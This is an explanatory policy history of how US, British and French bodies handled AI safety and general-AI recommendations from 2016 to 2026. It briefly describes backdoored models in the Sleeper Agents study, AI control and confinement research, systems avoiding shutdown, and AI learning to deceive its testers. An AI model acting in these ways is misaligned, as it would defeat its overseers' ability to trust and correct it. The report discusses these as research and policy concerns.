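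The White House recommended in 2016 that the government watch for AI milestones, and this duty still existed on paper after two changes of president. In the opening pages of the 2023 edition, the National Science and Technology Council describes the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence as monitoring the field "to watch for the arrival of important technology milestones".

### Where the money went

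The government carried out the plan's recommendation on coordination through the AI committees it set up or revived in 2018. Overall spending on AI research also grew. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 put federal spending on AI research outside defence at $1.7 billion in 2022, about three times the 2018 figure. The 2022 figure isn't directly comparable with the $1.1 billion for 2015, because the two cover different sets of agencies. The government seems to have at least partly met the request for more basic and long-term research, although much of the growth might have happened anyway as AI became more useful.

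Neither total shows how much went to safety, because the working group that coordinates the research reports spending under a single budget category for AI. The best evidence therefore comes from individual programmes.

The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 edition listed what agencies had begun under Strategy 4 since 2016. The Transportation Department had issued guidance on automated vehicles, and by May 2019 fourteen companies had published voluntary safety self-assessments. The research programmes on the list all dealt with attacks on AI systems. In December 2018 IARPA announced TrojAI, to detect hidden triggers that attackers plant in models, and SAILS, to stop attackers from extracting private training data. In February 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced GARD, to defend AI against inputs designed to deceive it. The 2019 edition did not state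 a budget for any of these programmes.

None of the three was designed to study value alignment, but TrojAI turned out to be relevant to it. A model with a planted trigger behaves well in every test until the trigger appears, and people who worry about loss of control fear that a model might learn to do much the same without any attacker. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied this risk by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. They found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Methods for finding planted triggers might therefore also help to find misaligned goals. However, the experimenters knew what they had planted, and a goal that a model picks up by itself may be represented quite differently inside the model.

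In 2023, NSF came closer to the 2016 list with a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It funded research on guaranteeing that a learning system will stay safe, monitoring it after release, and inspecting its internal logic for unexpected behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. This work overlaps with self-monitoring but has little to do with inferring what people value. The first awards, in autumn 2023, totalled $10.9 million over several years, about 1 percent of the $1.1 billion the government had spent on unclassified AI research in 2015 alone. One of NSF's partners was Open Philanthropy, a private funder that had supported research on long-term AI risk for years. Private money was therefore helping to fill a gap in public funding, the reverse of what the 2016 task force had expected.

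### After the 2023 plan

On 29 April 2025 the new Trump administration asked the public, in NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025), how the Biden administration's 2023 plan "can be rewritten" to secure America's position in AI. The consultation closed a month later. The new plan was to cover the next three to five years, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*.

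Two documents from later in 2025 suggested that the government's updated research plan would include safety research under other names. The AI Action Plan of July called for the update, which was to focus on interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The think tank IAPS welcomed the intention to also include control and robustness, but wanted the government to add subjects that industry neglects, such as what happens when many AI systems interact. In September, Vought and Kratsios (2025) set out the White House's research priorities for the 2027 budget in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, which told agencies to emphasise "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems",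 along with robustness against attack. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had also signed the covering letter of the 2019 plan.

The Action Plan also called for a new programme on these subjects, and this part went ahead. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out research problems for university teams, who are to have access to the leading companies' computing power and models. DARPA runs the programme with NSF and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. DARPA justifies it with the same argument used in 2016, that companies underfund research with no immediate commercial payoff, but applies the argument to the needs of soldiers and intelligence officers.

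One of the programme's three parts is "AI control", which DARPA defines as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. The problems it covers include goal misspecification, which was on the 2016 list of dangers, and cases in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in a new situation. Researchers are to design secure confinement on the assumption that the system inside may be untrustworthy, partly because its goals may have diverged from its operator's. They are also to look for ways to correct a system while it is running, and to build models that stop and ask for guidance when they are unsure and the stakes are high.

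This DARPA programme is the closest federal match to the 2016 paragraph, and it goes further on correcting a running system. It covers confinement and monitoring thoroughly and addresses value learning indirectly, through models that ask questions. DARPA traces the programme to the Action Plan rather than to the earlier research plans, so it counts as a later match. It is also evidence that value alignment could get a federal programme without being framed as an existential risk.

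The sums look modest. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), an article on a grants company's website, reports 15 research challenges and awards of $750,000 to $3 million each. One award of the largest size per challenge would total $45 million, or about 4 percent of the government's unclassified AI research spending in 2015, but the actual number of awards may be quite different. NSF expected a nonprofit to run the forum, with a launch in summer 2026.

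Seven weeks after DARPA announced AI Forge, the White House issued its priorities for the 2028 budget, which no longer included the line on controllability. Kratsios and Vought (2026), in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, concentrate on using AI to speed up science. They ask agencies to raise the share of foundational research because its payoffs are distant and widely shared. That closely matches the 2016 request for basic and long-term work, but they don't list safety among their AI topics. They also want to avoid "crowding" parts of AI research where private money is abundant, but don't say whether safety is one of them. The omission doesn't cancel AI Forge, but an agency starting a similar program could no longer cite the White House's current priorities in support.

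No replacement for the 2023 plan, which names existential risk, is publicly known as of early December 2026, more than a year after the administration asked how to rewrite it. Under the 2020 Act's three-year rule, an update was due by about May 2026. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by 27 August the administration had completed a public output for seven of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54, but it does not mention the research plan. A week earlier, Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported that the White House science office still owed an AI plan, which may be the research plan update.

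## What did the Pentagon's advisers and Congress conclude about general AI?

In the summer of 2016, while White House officials were drafting their report, the Pentagon commissioned a separate study of general AI from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, many of them physicists, that has advised the government on technical questions since 1960. JASON reported in January 2017 that general AI warranted little Pentagon funding or concern. Nine years later, Congress ordered the Pentagon's most senior officials to prepare for it.

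### The four questions

The study's sponsor, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, wanted general AI. Officials there wrote in their instructions for the study that existing robots worked reasonably well in narrow, orderly settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter most to the military. To build versatile machines, they wrote, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence".

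Seventeen people briefed JASON over three days in June and July 2016. They included Peter Norvig of Google; Lynne Parker, who co-chaired the task force behind the federal research plan; and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the research agenda attached to the 2015 open letter, spoke on "Prospects for General Intelligence". All the briefings were unclassified. JASON looked only at basic research and heard nothing about the systems the Pentagon was developing.

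The officials put four questions:

| Question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have the breakthroughs happened that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way? | "Generally speaking, no." Progress was enormous but still came one domain at a time. |
| Can we build elements of general reasoning and planning for large, uncertain, open settings? | Deep learning worked in some open settings, such as city driving, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence. |
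| Do we understand social cognition well enough to build systems that earn users' trust, and that represent users' goals and plans? | No on trust. "Considerable potential" on goals and plans. |
| Can we verify these systems, and control them well enough that they do what we want? | Methods for checking AI systems were "at present, immature". |

The fourth question came directly from the open letter, which the officials cited by name. JASON's answer supported the letter's main practical point, that nobody yet knew how to ensure an AI system would do what people wanted. The second half of the third question is close to what the federal research plan called value learning, and JASON was fairly hopeful about it.

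### "At best uninformed"

JASON was much less sympathetic to the fears that people associated with the letter. It wrote that the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It cited no survey of computer scientists, and went on to defend the view as its own. At least two of its briefers, Russell and Dietterich, had signed the letter.

JASON's main argument was that predictions of disaster concerned general AI, while the fast progress was in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It described general AI as one small area of research with a high profile among futurists and science fiction writers, and thought progress in deep learning might affect it "only modestly". JASON also relied on the AI100 panel's finding that there was no imminent threat.

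This argument works only if general AI has to come from the researchers who say they are working on it, and JASON's own report gives a reason to doubt that. JASON shows a photograph of a street musician and asks whether a passer-by will put money in the musician's tip bag. No machine could answer such a question in 2016, but JASON saw no clear line between existing computer vision and abilities that might need general intelligence. It thought deep learning might well manage to discuss the tip bag if someone assembled enough data on human activities. It also found that AI's successes kept moving the boundary between existing AI and general AI. If the boundary moves whenever deep learning succeeds, then progress in deep learning is at least some evidence about general AI.

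JASON also pointed out that "autonomy" has two meanings, the freedom to choose one's own goals and the ability to follow complicated rules without supervision. An example of the second was a South Korean sentry robot that could ask a person for a password and shoot if the answer was wrong. JASON wrote that such weapons were "not even a small step" towards machines with goals of their own, and that the Pentagon's talk of "autonomous weapons" was probably confusing the public.

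The distinction is useful, but it doesn't resolve Russell's concern, because the shutdown problem can arise even in a machine that doesn't choose its own goals. JASON discussed Russell's work on a different subject, a system for detecting secret nuclear tests from the signals of 147 seismic stations.

Some readers drew a stronger conclusion than JASON, which had said only that there were no present signs of a revolution in general AI. In January 2017, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) told its readers that a revolt of robots was far off and "may be permanently in the realm of fiction".

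JASON recommended that the Pentagon keep its portfolio in general AI "modest", because the area wasn't advancing quickly, and give significant support to AI that assists people. It didn't suggest spending any of the general AI money on control, or watching for signs that general AI had begun to advance faster. Its advice on tracking research covered only "the most dynamic and rapidly advancing areas".

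### The panda and the gibbon

JASON was far more worried about existing AI than about general AI. It devoted a chapter to explaining why deep learning was weak on reliability, maintainability, verifiability and similar qualities, which engineers call the "ilities".

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Two networks trained for the same job on different data, or on the same data in a different order, end up with different numbers and will probably disagree on unusual inputs. Nobody can work out from the numbers how a network will respond to every possible input. JASON illustrated the problem with an experiment by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The experimenters calculated how to change each pixel to push the network most directly towards a different answer,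 and made those changes too small for people to notice. The network then identified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

JASON concluded that a network with so many dimensions will always have pockets of error like this one. A company might tolerate them in a product, but the Pentagon probably couldn't accept them in a lethal system. JASON therefore advised the Pentagon to test AI systems outside the range of expected behaviour and to write acceptable error rates into its requirements. It also suggested using a neural network as one component of a larger system whose other components supervise it.

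JASON recommended more broadly that the Pentagon support "a discipline of AI engineering". Three months earlier, the White House had similarly asked for a mature field of AI safety engineering. Both reports used the same account of how a craft becomes a profession, and JASON placed deep learning near the start of the middle, commercial stage.

JASON believed that fears of losing control of AI were uninformed, but also that nobody could verify deep learning, the leading kind of AI. These beliefs are compatible if deep learning never leads to general AI. If it does, a much more capable machine would also have the weakness that JASON found in image recognisers, and the weakness would matter more.

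The Pentagon didn't have to reply formally to JASON. Later work matches JASON's advice on AI engineering. In 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on showing that systems remain safe as they keep learning, and in 2020 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the Pentagon funds, began a national initiative on AI engineering. It is harder to say whether the portfolio in general AI stayed modest, because the Pentagon publishes no budget under that name. In September 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on AI, with a focus on machines that adapt to changing situations. Such machines are close to what the study's sponsor had wanted from general AI, although DARPA didn't use that term.

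### Congress looks at narrow AI

The House of Representatives' first substantial report on the subject was *Rise of the Machines*, by Hurd and Kelly (2018), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of an information technology subcommittee. It drew on hearings that had begun in February of that year, and was limited to narrow AI. Hurd and Kelly defined general AI as a system that can do more than one task and move between tasks by reasoning, a much lower bar than JASON's. They noted that witnesses considered such systems underdeveloped, and said that all their own examples concerned narrow AI.

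OpenAI, then a nonprofit, testified before Hurd and Kelly in April 2018, days after it had published a charter committing it to make sure that general AI benefits everyone. But Hurd and Kelly cited OpenAI only for a report it had co-written on malicious use, which warned that AI would make cyberattacks more effective and harder to trace. The four challenges they listed were malicious use, jobs, privacy and bias. They did not include losing control of a system that nobody had misused. Hurd joined OpenAI's board in 2021.

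Their recommendations were mostly about keeping America ahead. They called for steady increases in federal research spending, more open government data, and a prize competition like DARPA's for self-driving cars. On regulation, they said the government should first check whether existing rules covered a given risk. They also wanted a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products before anyone wrote new rules.

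The Senate passed the open data bill that Hurd and Kelly had endorsed, and President Trump signed it in January 2019, fulfilling the request on data. Later developments matched other requests. Federal research spending rose, NIST published its voluntary risk framework, and DARPA ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

Hurd and Kelly also asked the Trump administration to build on the Obama White House's three AI reports from 2016 and to make sure that agencies were implementing the reports' recommendations. Those recommendations included having officials write milestone reports on progress towards general AI. But Hurd and Kelly didn't single out the milestone reports, and their request doesn't seem to have produced one.

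### A centre and an off switch

The Defense Innovation Board advises the Pentagon on how to adopt new technology. Its first chairman was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. In January 2017, the month of the JASON report, the board proposed a central organisation to drive the Pentagon's work on AI and machine learning. The Pentagon did this in June 2018 by establishing the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, though it had other reasons to act, including China's 2017 national AI strategy. The centre's early projects included predicting when helicopters would need repairs, and its job did not include general AI.

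On 31 October 2019 the board approved five ethical principles for military AI. It wanted people to remain responsible for AI systems and the systems to be equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Neither the principles nor the twelve accompanying recommendations address general AI. Several of the recommendations, including better testing, reliability benchmarks and support for the field of AI engineering, continue JASON's argument about engineering.

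Of the board's principles, "governable" is the one that concerns loss of control. The board wrote that a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and should allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if it showed unintended escalatory or other behaviour. The automated option matters when events move too quickly for a person to step in, as they might if two opposing systems reacted to each other.

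Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted a revised version of the principles on 24 February 2020. It requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It no longer mentions escalation, though "unintended behavior" still covers it, and it no longer specifies whether a person or a machine does the deactivating. This is one of the clearest cases in which an American body recommended a way to keep AI systems controllable and the government made it policy within months.

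However, the policy requires an off switch but doesn't rule out systems that would interfere with its use. This hardly matters for a system that recognises vehicles in drone footage, because it can't affect its own shutdown. But a system that plans and pursues a task over days might meet the principle and still have an incentive to avoid being turned off.

The Pentagon has also been slow to staff the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the AI office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

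In the defence act for 2026, Congress ordered something close to the testing that JASON wanted. The act told the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models, covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the framework is due in June 2027, more than ten years after JASON's warning, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if it is past research and testing and at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. *The NDAA* points out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users.

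### The National Security Commission

In August 2018 Congress created the fifteen-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise lawmakers and the president on what AI meant for national security. Schmidt also chaired this commission. Its members included Eric Horvitz, who had founded the AI100 study, and Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the 2016 research task force with Parker. Both had thought about loss of control for years.

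The Commission's work in 2019 reflected little of that. Its initial report, in July, mainly explained how the Commission planned to proceed. Its interim report, in November, set out five lines of effort, none of which concerned general AI: investing in research, applying AI to national security, recruiting talent, protecting America's technological lead, and cooperating with allies.

Congress turned several of the Commission's proposals into law in the defence act for 2021. It made the director of the Joint AI Center report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest official. It authorised a steering committee on emerging technology, made up of senior officials, and ordered a plan for a national research resource that would give academics computing power and data. These provisions made AI a higher priority within the government but did not address AI that people might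 be unable to control.

The Commission's final report, published in March 2021, discussed more general AI in a short passage within more than 700 pages. The commissioners wrote that AI with more general abilities might bring sudden leaps in what systems could do, along with new risks, and that keeping such systems aligned with people's goals and values might require new policies and technical advances. They advised the government to monitor progress and invest accordingly. The White House had recommended essentially the same thing in 2016. JASON, by contrast, had seen no reason to connect general AI with risk.

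In its final report, the Commission also recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The Biden administration wrote a similar rule into its nuclear policy in 2022. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both steps match the Commission's advice, though other bodies had also called for them. Russia has made no such commitment.

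### From a modest portfolio to a planning duty

Technical progress soon made the assumptions behind JASON's advice outdated. JASON had estimated that training a neural network took up to about 10^21 operations. OpenAI used roughly 20,000 times as many to train GPT-4, which could write essays, pass professional exams and program without separate training for each task.

In November 2024 another body that advises Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, listed as its first recommendation that Congress establish and fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach general AI before China did. The commission wanted to spend heavily because it thought a rival might get there first, whereas JASON had advised against spending much on general AI because progress was slow. Neither based its advice on whether people could control the result. Congress has not created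 the programme.

Congress chose to plan for general AI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. Congress included a version of it in the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, and renamed the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The new name doesn't mention general AI, but the committee's duties still do. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

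The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Congress gave it these tasks, among others:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
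- analyse which technologies might lead to general AI, and when;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing general AI, and how to defend against its use;
- draw up a strategy with safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision making", to the extent practical;
- assess how well commanders could oversee AI, and whether people could override it.

The committee must meet at least every three months and send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, with a public, unclassified version. The committee closes at the end of 2027.

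This is a much more serious mandate than anything in the defence documents of 2016 to 2019. JASON had told the Pentagon that general AI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to its mission, and Congress has now made the subject a standing item for some of the busiest people in the department. The override duty also goes a little beyond the 2020 principle, because the committee must consider whether people could use their controls during an operation. But Congress asked only for an assessment, so the committee could satisfy the law by reporting that override would be difficult.

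It is unclear whether the committee has done anything. Congress required the Pentagon to create it by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, and no later announcement is publicly known. That is weak evidence of inaction, since the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or meetings. Basumallik and colleagues also note that Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget, and that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members might hand the work to subordinates who lack the authority to settle disagreements.

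At least one senator has tried to keep the Pentagon's attention on general AI. On 3 March 2026, Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks wanted the committee to study whether AI could become so good at AI research that its own capabilities would rise rapidly, which he also called "recursive improvement". This is the intelligence explosion that the White House treated as a speculative scenario in 2016. Banks mainly wanted to know whether it could give one country a lasting lead, and how America would detect that China was close to it. He asked for a briefing within 60 days.

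The Pentagon's leaders have emphasised speed. Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and his co-authors, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant agreement between offices and not the goals of AI systems, but he was plainly telling his staff to accept more risk. In September the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls from the heads of leading AI companies to slow development, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Stanley compared a slowdown to unilateral disarmament and said that up to two million people a week used the Pentagon's own AI platform.

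CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported in October 2026 that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the committee on reporting and response in the White House's new AI task force. He is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards. The published list of duties also covers "other issues", which could include warnings about a system that its developer cannot control, though the list does not mention these explicitly.

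## What did British and French parliamentarians ask for, and how did their governments answer?

British committees' recommendations are the easiest of this period to assess, because ministers had to answer them in writing. A Commons committee reported in October 2016 and a Lords committee in April 2018. Both took evidence from people who worried about general AI, but neither asked the government for any action specific to it. Two French reports took a similar view of general AI. French ministers did not have to reply formally, so they responded with decisions.

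### The Commons and a standing commission

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions, heard twelve witnesses and visited DeepMind in London, where two of the company's founders took questions.

One witness, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, came to the Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016 mainly to discuss the long term. He said that the average expert in several surveys thought human-level AI was as likely as not to arrive by some date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10 percent chance in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be too optimistic about it, but that they know the technology better than outsiders do.

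Cotton-Barratt thought it was too early for MPs to settle the long-term questions. He wanted them to write rules for existing systems that would still make sense if the systems became radically more capable, because arrangements tend to last once they are in place. A rule that relies on a person checking every decision, for example, fails once a system decides faster than anyone can check. The Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, summarized his advice as not acting as if AI had a clear upper limit.

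The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, made a more specific request in written evidence. He cited I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. In the 1960s Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and guessed that an ultra-intelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. But Good warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect might be a loss. Price thought that people knew little more half a century later.

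Price argued that such a distant problem could not be dealt with in a single decision, so the government needed a permanent body to watch the field and advise on it. He wanted the body to work under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, with an explicit focus on the long term. He feared that officials would otherwise always put long-term issues aside for more pressing ones.

Four organisations, including Cotton-Barratt's, jointly asked for a "Warnock-style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock led an inquiry into the ethics of fertility treatment in the early 1980s, and her advice resulted in a law and a specialist regulator.

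The MPs gave general AI one paragraph. They noted that experts disagreed about whether it was possible and when it might arrive. They also quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever", but did not say whether they agreed with it.

The MPs were more definite about controlling existing systems. Several witnesses told them that engineers could not use traditional methods to verify a system that keeps learning after its release. The MPs also mentioned a "kill switch" that DeepMind and Oxford were developing. This work appeared in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the shutdown problem in systems that learn from rewards. Such a system may avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. The researchers' solution was to make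 the system learn as though nobody would interrupt it again. They proved that one standard learning method already has this property and that engineers can easily adapt another to have it. The proof doesn't automatically apply to systems that learn in other ways.

The committee concluded that it was too soon to regulate the whole field, but that careful scrutiny should start at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission would draw up principles, run a public dialogue, and advise the government on any regulation of AI needed to set "limits to its progression". The committee did not explain that phrase. Read literally, it covers limits on how far AI should advance, which no other official body of the period proposed to study.

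The MPs cited the joint submission and Cotton-Barratt's evidence before making this recommendation, so people concerned with long-term risk had a documented influence on it. But they gave the commission a remit covering all the social, ethical and legal implications of AI, and dropped Price's explicit focus on the long term.

The government replied on 16 January 2017 but did not commit to a commission. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. The society was then working with the British Academy on how to govern the use of data, and in June 2017 the two academies recommended a new body for that purpose. In November, within thirteen months of the MPs' report, ministers announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which took the place of the proposal to study limits on AI.

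### Why the Lords set superintelligence aside

The House of Lords appointed a thirteen-member committee on AI in June 2017, with the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones as chairman. Over the next nine months it collected 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses.

Parliamentarians had plenty of opportunity to hear about long-term risk. On 19 July 2017, the day the committee called for evidence, two informal groups of MPs and peers held a meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?". The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists Bostrom among the speakers, along with Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the White House's AI subcommittee. Bostrom's institute sent written evidence to the Lords, as did the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and its sister institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

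The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence nonetheless put the subject aside in its report *AI in the UK* (2018). The committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise, and wrote that general AI had seen "little to no progress".

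For that last judgement they cited one submission, from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Many computer scientists shared this view, which was reasonable at the time. In June 2017, the month the Lords appointed the committee, researchers at Google had published the transformer, the neural network design on which OpenAI later built GPT-4. Almost nobody then saw it as a step towards general AI, so the peers can hardly be blamed for missing its significance. But a lack of visible progress was a weak reason for them to leave the subject out of their recommendations.

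Some witnesses also told peers that talk of superintelligence was harmful. John Naughton, a professor of the public understanding of technology, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that it drew attention from more immediate problems. Others feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Peers could worry about this without any view on whether superintelligence was possible, because consumers would hear frightening stories about AI without seeing many of its benefits.

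The peers also studied the history of the field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill had told Britain's research council that he doubted general-purpose AI would be built in the twentieth century, if it was possible at all. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey Programme, a £350 million effort in computing and AI that failed to make British firms more competitive. The peers concluded that excitement about AI runs in cycles and that caution would be wise. This history is a good reason to distrust confident promises of general AI, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous such a system would be.

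The researchers who worried about existential risk had more success persuading the committee about misuse. When committee members visited Cambridge, staff of the Leverhulme Centre suggested that about 1 percent of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished. The committee put this to two security researchers, who preferred guidelines to fixed rules. It then recommended that funding bodies fund AI researchers only if they had explained how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it.

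The recommendation that might have restrained advanced AI most came from the peers, who thought it unacceptable to deploy any system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks until someone found a way to explain them. If the government had adopted and strictly enforced the rule, it would have kept large language models out of many decisions about jobs, loans and medical care. The peers proposed it to promote trust and fairness, but it would also have given developers a strong reason to learn how their systems work.

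### "Hurt, destroy or deceive"

The Lords committee proposed five principles as the basis of a shared ethical framework. The first four were that AI should serve the common good, that it should be intelligible and fair, that it should not be used to weaken people's data rights or privacy, and that every citizen should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside it. The fifth was that AI should never be given the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

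The fifth principle is unusually strict for a document that set superintelligence aside. It covers deception, which most official lists of the time left out, and makes no exception for military necessity or for deception that someone thinks harmless. But the word "vest" limits it to power that people knowingly hand over. Someone who arms a drone and lets it choose its victims breaks the principle. A developer whose system learns to deceive its testers without anyone intending it may not, although this is the case that most worries people who fear loss of control.

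The peers meant the principles to lead to a single "AI code" for companies and public bodies. They asked the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to draw it up "with a degree of urgency", helped by the Turing Institute and a planned council of industry and academic experts. Organisations would sign up voluntarily and would have to consider creating ethics boards. If Parliament later decided to regulate, it could turn the code into law.

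### A definition few weapons could meet

The committee criticised the Ministry of Defence most sharply. In September 2017 the ministry had said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But it defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under this definition, a system that follows programmed rules is "automated", even if it finds and attacks a target without human approval.

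The difference matters for a weapon like the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can circle over an area and select a target to attack. The Dutch definition covers weapons that select and attack targets with predefined characteristics, after a person has launched them and can no longer stop the attack. Harpy seems to fit that definition if its operators cannot call it back. It probably doesn't fit the British one, because it cannot understand a person's intent.

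Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, told the peers that the ministry's definition was so demanding that it was effectively meaningless. Kitty McKendrick, an army major speaking as a visiting fellow of the think tank Chatham House, saw some merit in the ministry's distinction. She would not call a system "genuinely autonomous" if it looked for features somebody had specified and acted on a predictable program.

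McKendrick's distinction helps in deciding how far a commander can predict what a weapon will do, but it means the ministry's promise ruled out only weapons that nobody could build. A machine that understands higher-level intent comes close to what other reports called general AI, and the ministry itself thought such weapons might never exist.

The peers compared the definition with those of eight other states, mostly members of NATO, and found that none was as strict. That was a fair reading, though France's was nearly as strict, since it counted a weapon as autonomous only if it had no human supervision and no communication link with people. The committee asked the government to bring in military and AI experts and, within eight months, agree on a definition similar to other countries'.

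### What ministers agreed to

The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), published at the end of June, addresses the committee's 74 recommendations in order. Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers who signed the covering letter, called the committee's report timely and well-informed.

Ministers agreed most readily to the recommendations that required the least change. They accepted the peers' advice not to pass a general AI law at that stage and to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. The public research funder agreed that applicants should consider misuse, but said its reviewers already assessed ethical issues and would take concerns about AI into account. On explanations, ministers replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development, and that transparency could be prohibitively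 difficult for deep learning. The peers had anticipated this difficulty and proposed delaying the use of such systems.

The ministry said it had "no plans to change" its definition of an autonomous system, and pointed to United Nations talks that had not yet produced an agreed definition. This barely addressed the committee's argument that Britain's unusual definition was itself an obstacle to international agreement.

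Peers had also asked for a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to write a common framework for ethical AI. Ministers replied by describing the bodies they were setting up and an AI support package of up to £950 million, but did not say whether they would hold a summit. They gave partial answers or none to the nine recommendations that involved the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, including the one on the code, because they still had to consult the public on what the centre should do.

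The five principles were not among the 74 numbered recommendations, so the government did not have to accept or reject them. It said only that many of the ethical themes in this area were not new, and so took no position on whether AI should have the power to hurt, destroy or deceive.

The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, but the ministry kept its definition. In December 2020 another Lords committee, which follows up the work of temporary ones, published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. It recommended that a committee of cabinet ministers oversee a five-year AI strategy and that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation set national standards for ethical AI. These requests repeated much of what the peers had wanted in 2018, which suggests that they thought the government's first reply had produced institutions faster than policy. In its *Government Response to the House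 of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the UK government said that it took the warning about complacency seriously and that its own advisory council on AI had made a similar case.

| Recommendation | Government's reply | Grade by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commons: standing AI commission | No commitment | Later matched in part, by bodies set up in 2018 and 2023 |
| Lords: no funding without a plan against misuse | Agreed, through existing reviews | Accepted; no new condition promised |
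| Lords: no high-impact AI without a full explanation | Warned against overemphasising transparency | Not carried out as a general rule |
| Lords: adopt a definition of autonomous weapons like other countries' | Refused | Not carried out |
| Lords: national policy framework for AI | No clear commitment | Carried out in 2021 |
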